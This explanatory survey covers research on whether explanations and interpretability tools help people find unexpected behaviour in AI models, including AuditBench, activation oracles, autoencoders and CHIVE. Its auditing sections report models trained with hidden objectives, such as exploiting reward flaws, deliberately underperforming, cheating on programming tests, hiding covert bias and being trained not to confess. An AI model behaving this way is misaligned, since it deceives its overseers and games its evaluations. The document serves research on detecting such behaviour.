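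People also tend to overestimate how well they understand something once they have an explanation of it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The participants who filled gaps in explanations with their own assumptions would have had little reason to doubt themselves, because they could use those assumptions to answer every question.

People can also use additional information as a substitute for checking the AI's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on different ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting its errors. A coarser display of uncertainty about relations led people to click fewer links, do fewer web searches and report relying more on the AI.

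### When explanations do help

Explanations seem to help most when people can check them against something other than the AI's answer. A student can compare an argument about a logic question with the wording of the question. Checking a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle is harder, because the student first has to translate the words into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason their two experiments had different results, but the experiments also used different models and explanations, so they cannot show which difference caused the results to differ.

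The other studies give some support to this idea. One of Warren and colleagues' participants, who had the source documents to compare with the explanation, wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." In the translation study, people with intermediate French could compare the transcript with what they heard, and they scored higher with it. People with only basic French scored slightly lower with the transcript, though these groups were tiny.

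Lim and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people check an AI's answer only when it takes little effort. This may be why most of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both documents for every claim, while people in earlier studies seldom clicked links to outside sources.

An evaluator who wants to understand a system, not just judge one output, can test an explanation on the system. If the explanation is "A foreign address is enough for a hold", the screener should hold a small foreign payment from an old account, and the evaluator can submit one to find out. Kruschel and colleagues' chatbot could query the model for participants, but they made only modest use of the available help.

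## Using explanations to find behaviour nobody expected

An evaluator who sees a surprising output can ask why the system produced it (the fact) rather than the output they expected (the foil). Finding behaviour nobody expected is harder, because the evaluator has to decide what to examine before anything looks wrong. For example, the payment screener's evaluator has no reason to ask why a small domestic payment passed, although they would learn from the answer that a foreign address would have led to a hold.

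### Unknown cues in images

Researchers first studied this problem with image classifiers that rely on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. When given backgrounds with no animal in them, the classifier chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time. Heat maps highlighted the backgrounds.

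The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a classifier that relied on a spurious cue, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound one. Most participants noticed that the heat maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the faulty classifier.

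An evaluator who doesn't know about a cue may have no images that contain it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on classifiers trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heat maps generally highlighted the tag in X-rays that contained it, but gave no clear sign that the classifier relied on tags when the X-ray had none. They also tended to highlight the tag when the classifier ignored it, which could cause false alarms. No method reliably revealed that a classifier relied on the blur.

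In a second study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for a faulty classifier.

| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the classifier. Concept scores measure how much a classifier depends on concepts the user chooses, so someone has to think of a cue before testing for it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible cue the user already suspects, but are ineffective for detecting unknown cues.

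This may be slightly too pessimistic. Among people who had not been warned, all three kinds of explanation significantly lowered the rating of the faulty classifier, and a neutral rating might lead a real evaluator to investigate further. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier games with human investigators. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. In the other, investigators could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed from their outputs alone. People who have learned the answer can't play the same game again,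 so researchers began using AI agents as investigators.

Some of the tools in these games read the model's activations:

- **Sparse autoencoders** break an activation down into a few active features from a large learned set. Each feature has a short description, such as "criticism of government".
- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The user can ask, for example, "What is the model's goal?"
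- **Natural-language autoencoders** turn an activation into a written description without needing a question.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts and predict nearby words, using only the model's activations. They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to give clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

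A natural-language autoencoder has two parts. A verbaliser V writes a description of an activation h, and a reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that description. Training reduces the average error:

error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently treated Russian as the user's first language. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in their original languages.

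The descriptions can also contain false details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a description from which R can recover the activation must contain enough information to identify it, but may not explain what the activation does.

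### AuditBench

AuditBench contains 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers trained each behaviour into the model with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave four versions for each behaviour.

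The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any of them was right. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
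| Model writes the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Agent chooses how the reply begins, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changes to activations intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model supplied the varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than chatting alone. The agent often failed to use these techniques. In two thirds of the runs where it was able to make the model under study continue plain text, it never did so.

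Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had been trained less strongly against confessing. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points over chatting alone.

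Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but reduced it slightly in both groups with stronger training against confessing. In one favourable case, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to features about regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

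Useful evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent didn't work out what to test and asked general questions about puzzles and code instead.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which briefly trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour to bring out any similar hidden one. Evaluators do not need to find the situation that triggers the behaviour, but they still need to suspect the behaviour itself, and each set of examples tests for only one.

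### Investigating natural behaviour with CHIVE

Hidden behaviours in auditing games are artificial. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, introduced a system called CHIVE to find unexpected behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model, and to explain what causes it. The name stands for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

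1. **Sample.** The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It writes a question about the cause and a yes/no test for whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, typically 5 to 15 times. After each edit, the target model answers again and another model applies the yes/no test.
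4. **Verify.** A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The screening step gives evaluators a question to investigate when they don't already suspect anything. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating models.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, to explain some animation code. The code included a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max and then adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, it therefore returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said that the range was 2 to 9. The agent tested several possible reasons:

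| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
| --- | --- |
| None | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Show the function without the other code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The names max and min suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma seems to have relied on that suggestion instead of the arithmetic. Renaming either one usually prevented the error, so each name was close to a but-for cause. The rest of the code made little difference.

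The agent's written conclusions are less reliable than its measurements. It listed the bug-finding experiment as evidence against the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism to stay helpful, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits to test other methods.

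CHIVE can also expose misleading reasoning without planting a hint. When a model had to choose two shows from a list for a story, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. But the show was first in the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

CHIVE investigates a behaviour only if it appears in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, so it misses rare failures. It also needs prompts that trigger the behaviour, just as the screener's evaluator needs foreign payments.

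### Whether reading activations improves predictions

The researchers turned CHIVE's experiments into a simulatability test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. It did this with the transcript alone and with each of the three activation-reading tools. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors.

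The table shows results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
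| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model and when the predictor could use the tools more often. Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, so bias against the tools is unlikely to explain the result.

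The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. Of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 3 (0.6%). They contained weaker supporting clues for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of edits that made no difference. Adding those clues to the transcript-only predictions barely improved them.

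Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up information about a streaming channel, but the user hadn't named one. It chose "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, which also appeared in the prompt as a default setting for an unrelated tool. The descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, so the predictor doubted that changing the default would matter. But changing it stopped Gemma from choosing "xqc".

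The test did not let predictors run edits or alter activations, because that could reveal the answer. An evaluator who can run the model would do better to try the edit. The negative result matters more for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it secretly suspected it was being tested. The researchers see the result as a bad sign for those cases, but not as direct evidence about them.

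### Training models to predict and explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train two Qwen models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion. After each response, the model had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour.

Both models became much better at this, including on conversations from a different source. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. The training also helped them recognise when planted hints had influenced their answers, though it had not specifically covered such hints.

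Before training, the smaller model always predicted that removing the user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. In cases where the opinion did affect the larger model's answer, that model never predicted the change before training and did so only 11% of the time afterwards.

The improvement does not seem to come from special access to the model's own thinking. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model and a Llama model on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for models' own explanations, but on simpler classification tasks.

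Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words improved the larger model's accuracy in reporting whether a planted hint had influenced its answer, from 59% to 68%, but did not improve the smaller model's. On CHIVE's cases, the trained explanations helped weaker observers predict the effects of edits but made stronger observers' predictions worse. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, and the stronger observers could already predict well without them.

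### Why tools help more with implanted behaviour

One reason is that artificial training can leave an obvious trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow topic. The differences revealed the topic even when the models read unrelated text. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking showed signs of baking in its activations when the text was about something else. An investigator can therefore look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt.

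That strategy fails for Gemma's coding error because the names max and min, which caused the error, were already in the prompt. An evaluator learns nothing new from a tool that detects those names unless the tool also shows that they caused the error.

Even implanted behaviours can be harder to find when a model learns them by imitating another model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions, then trained other models to imitate those models. The imitators showed the quirks about as often, but activation oracles identified the quirks in 16.3% of cases, compared with 41.1% for the originals. The best results generally required access to the model from before it was trained to have the quirk, which evaluators of real systems may not have.

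Activations may also contain little information about what would happen if the prompt changed. The payment screener's internal "hold back" flag shows that it held the payment, but not which changes would release it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that their improvements to the autoencoder helped with most auditing tasks, but not with judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. One possible explanation they suggest is that the activations contain little of the information needed for that judgment. Other possibilities are that current tools miss the information, or that finding it requires examining how the model's components interact.

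An auditing game also differs from the CHIVE test in that the investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour. In the CHIVE test, the behaviour is already given, and the task is to judge whether an edit would change it. So a tool that fails the CHIVE test could still help someone notice that something is wrong.

AuditBench and CHIVE both relied mainly on AI investigators, so neither measured how well human evaluators do with these tools. CHIVE's screening step also selects behaviour that surprises a language model guided by the researchers' examples, and that behaviour may not surprise a compliance officer. Users can change what the screening step looks for, so an evaluator could write down their own expectations and have it flag responses that contradict them.
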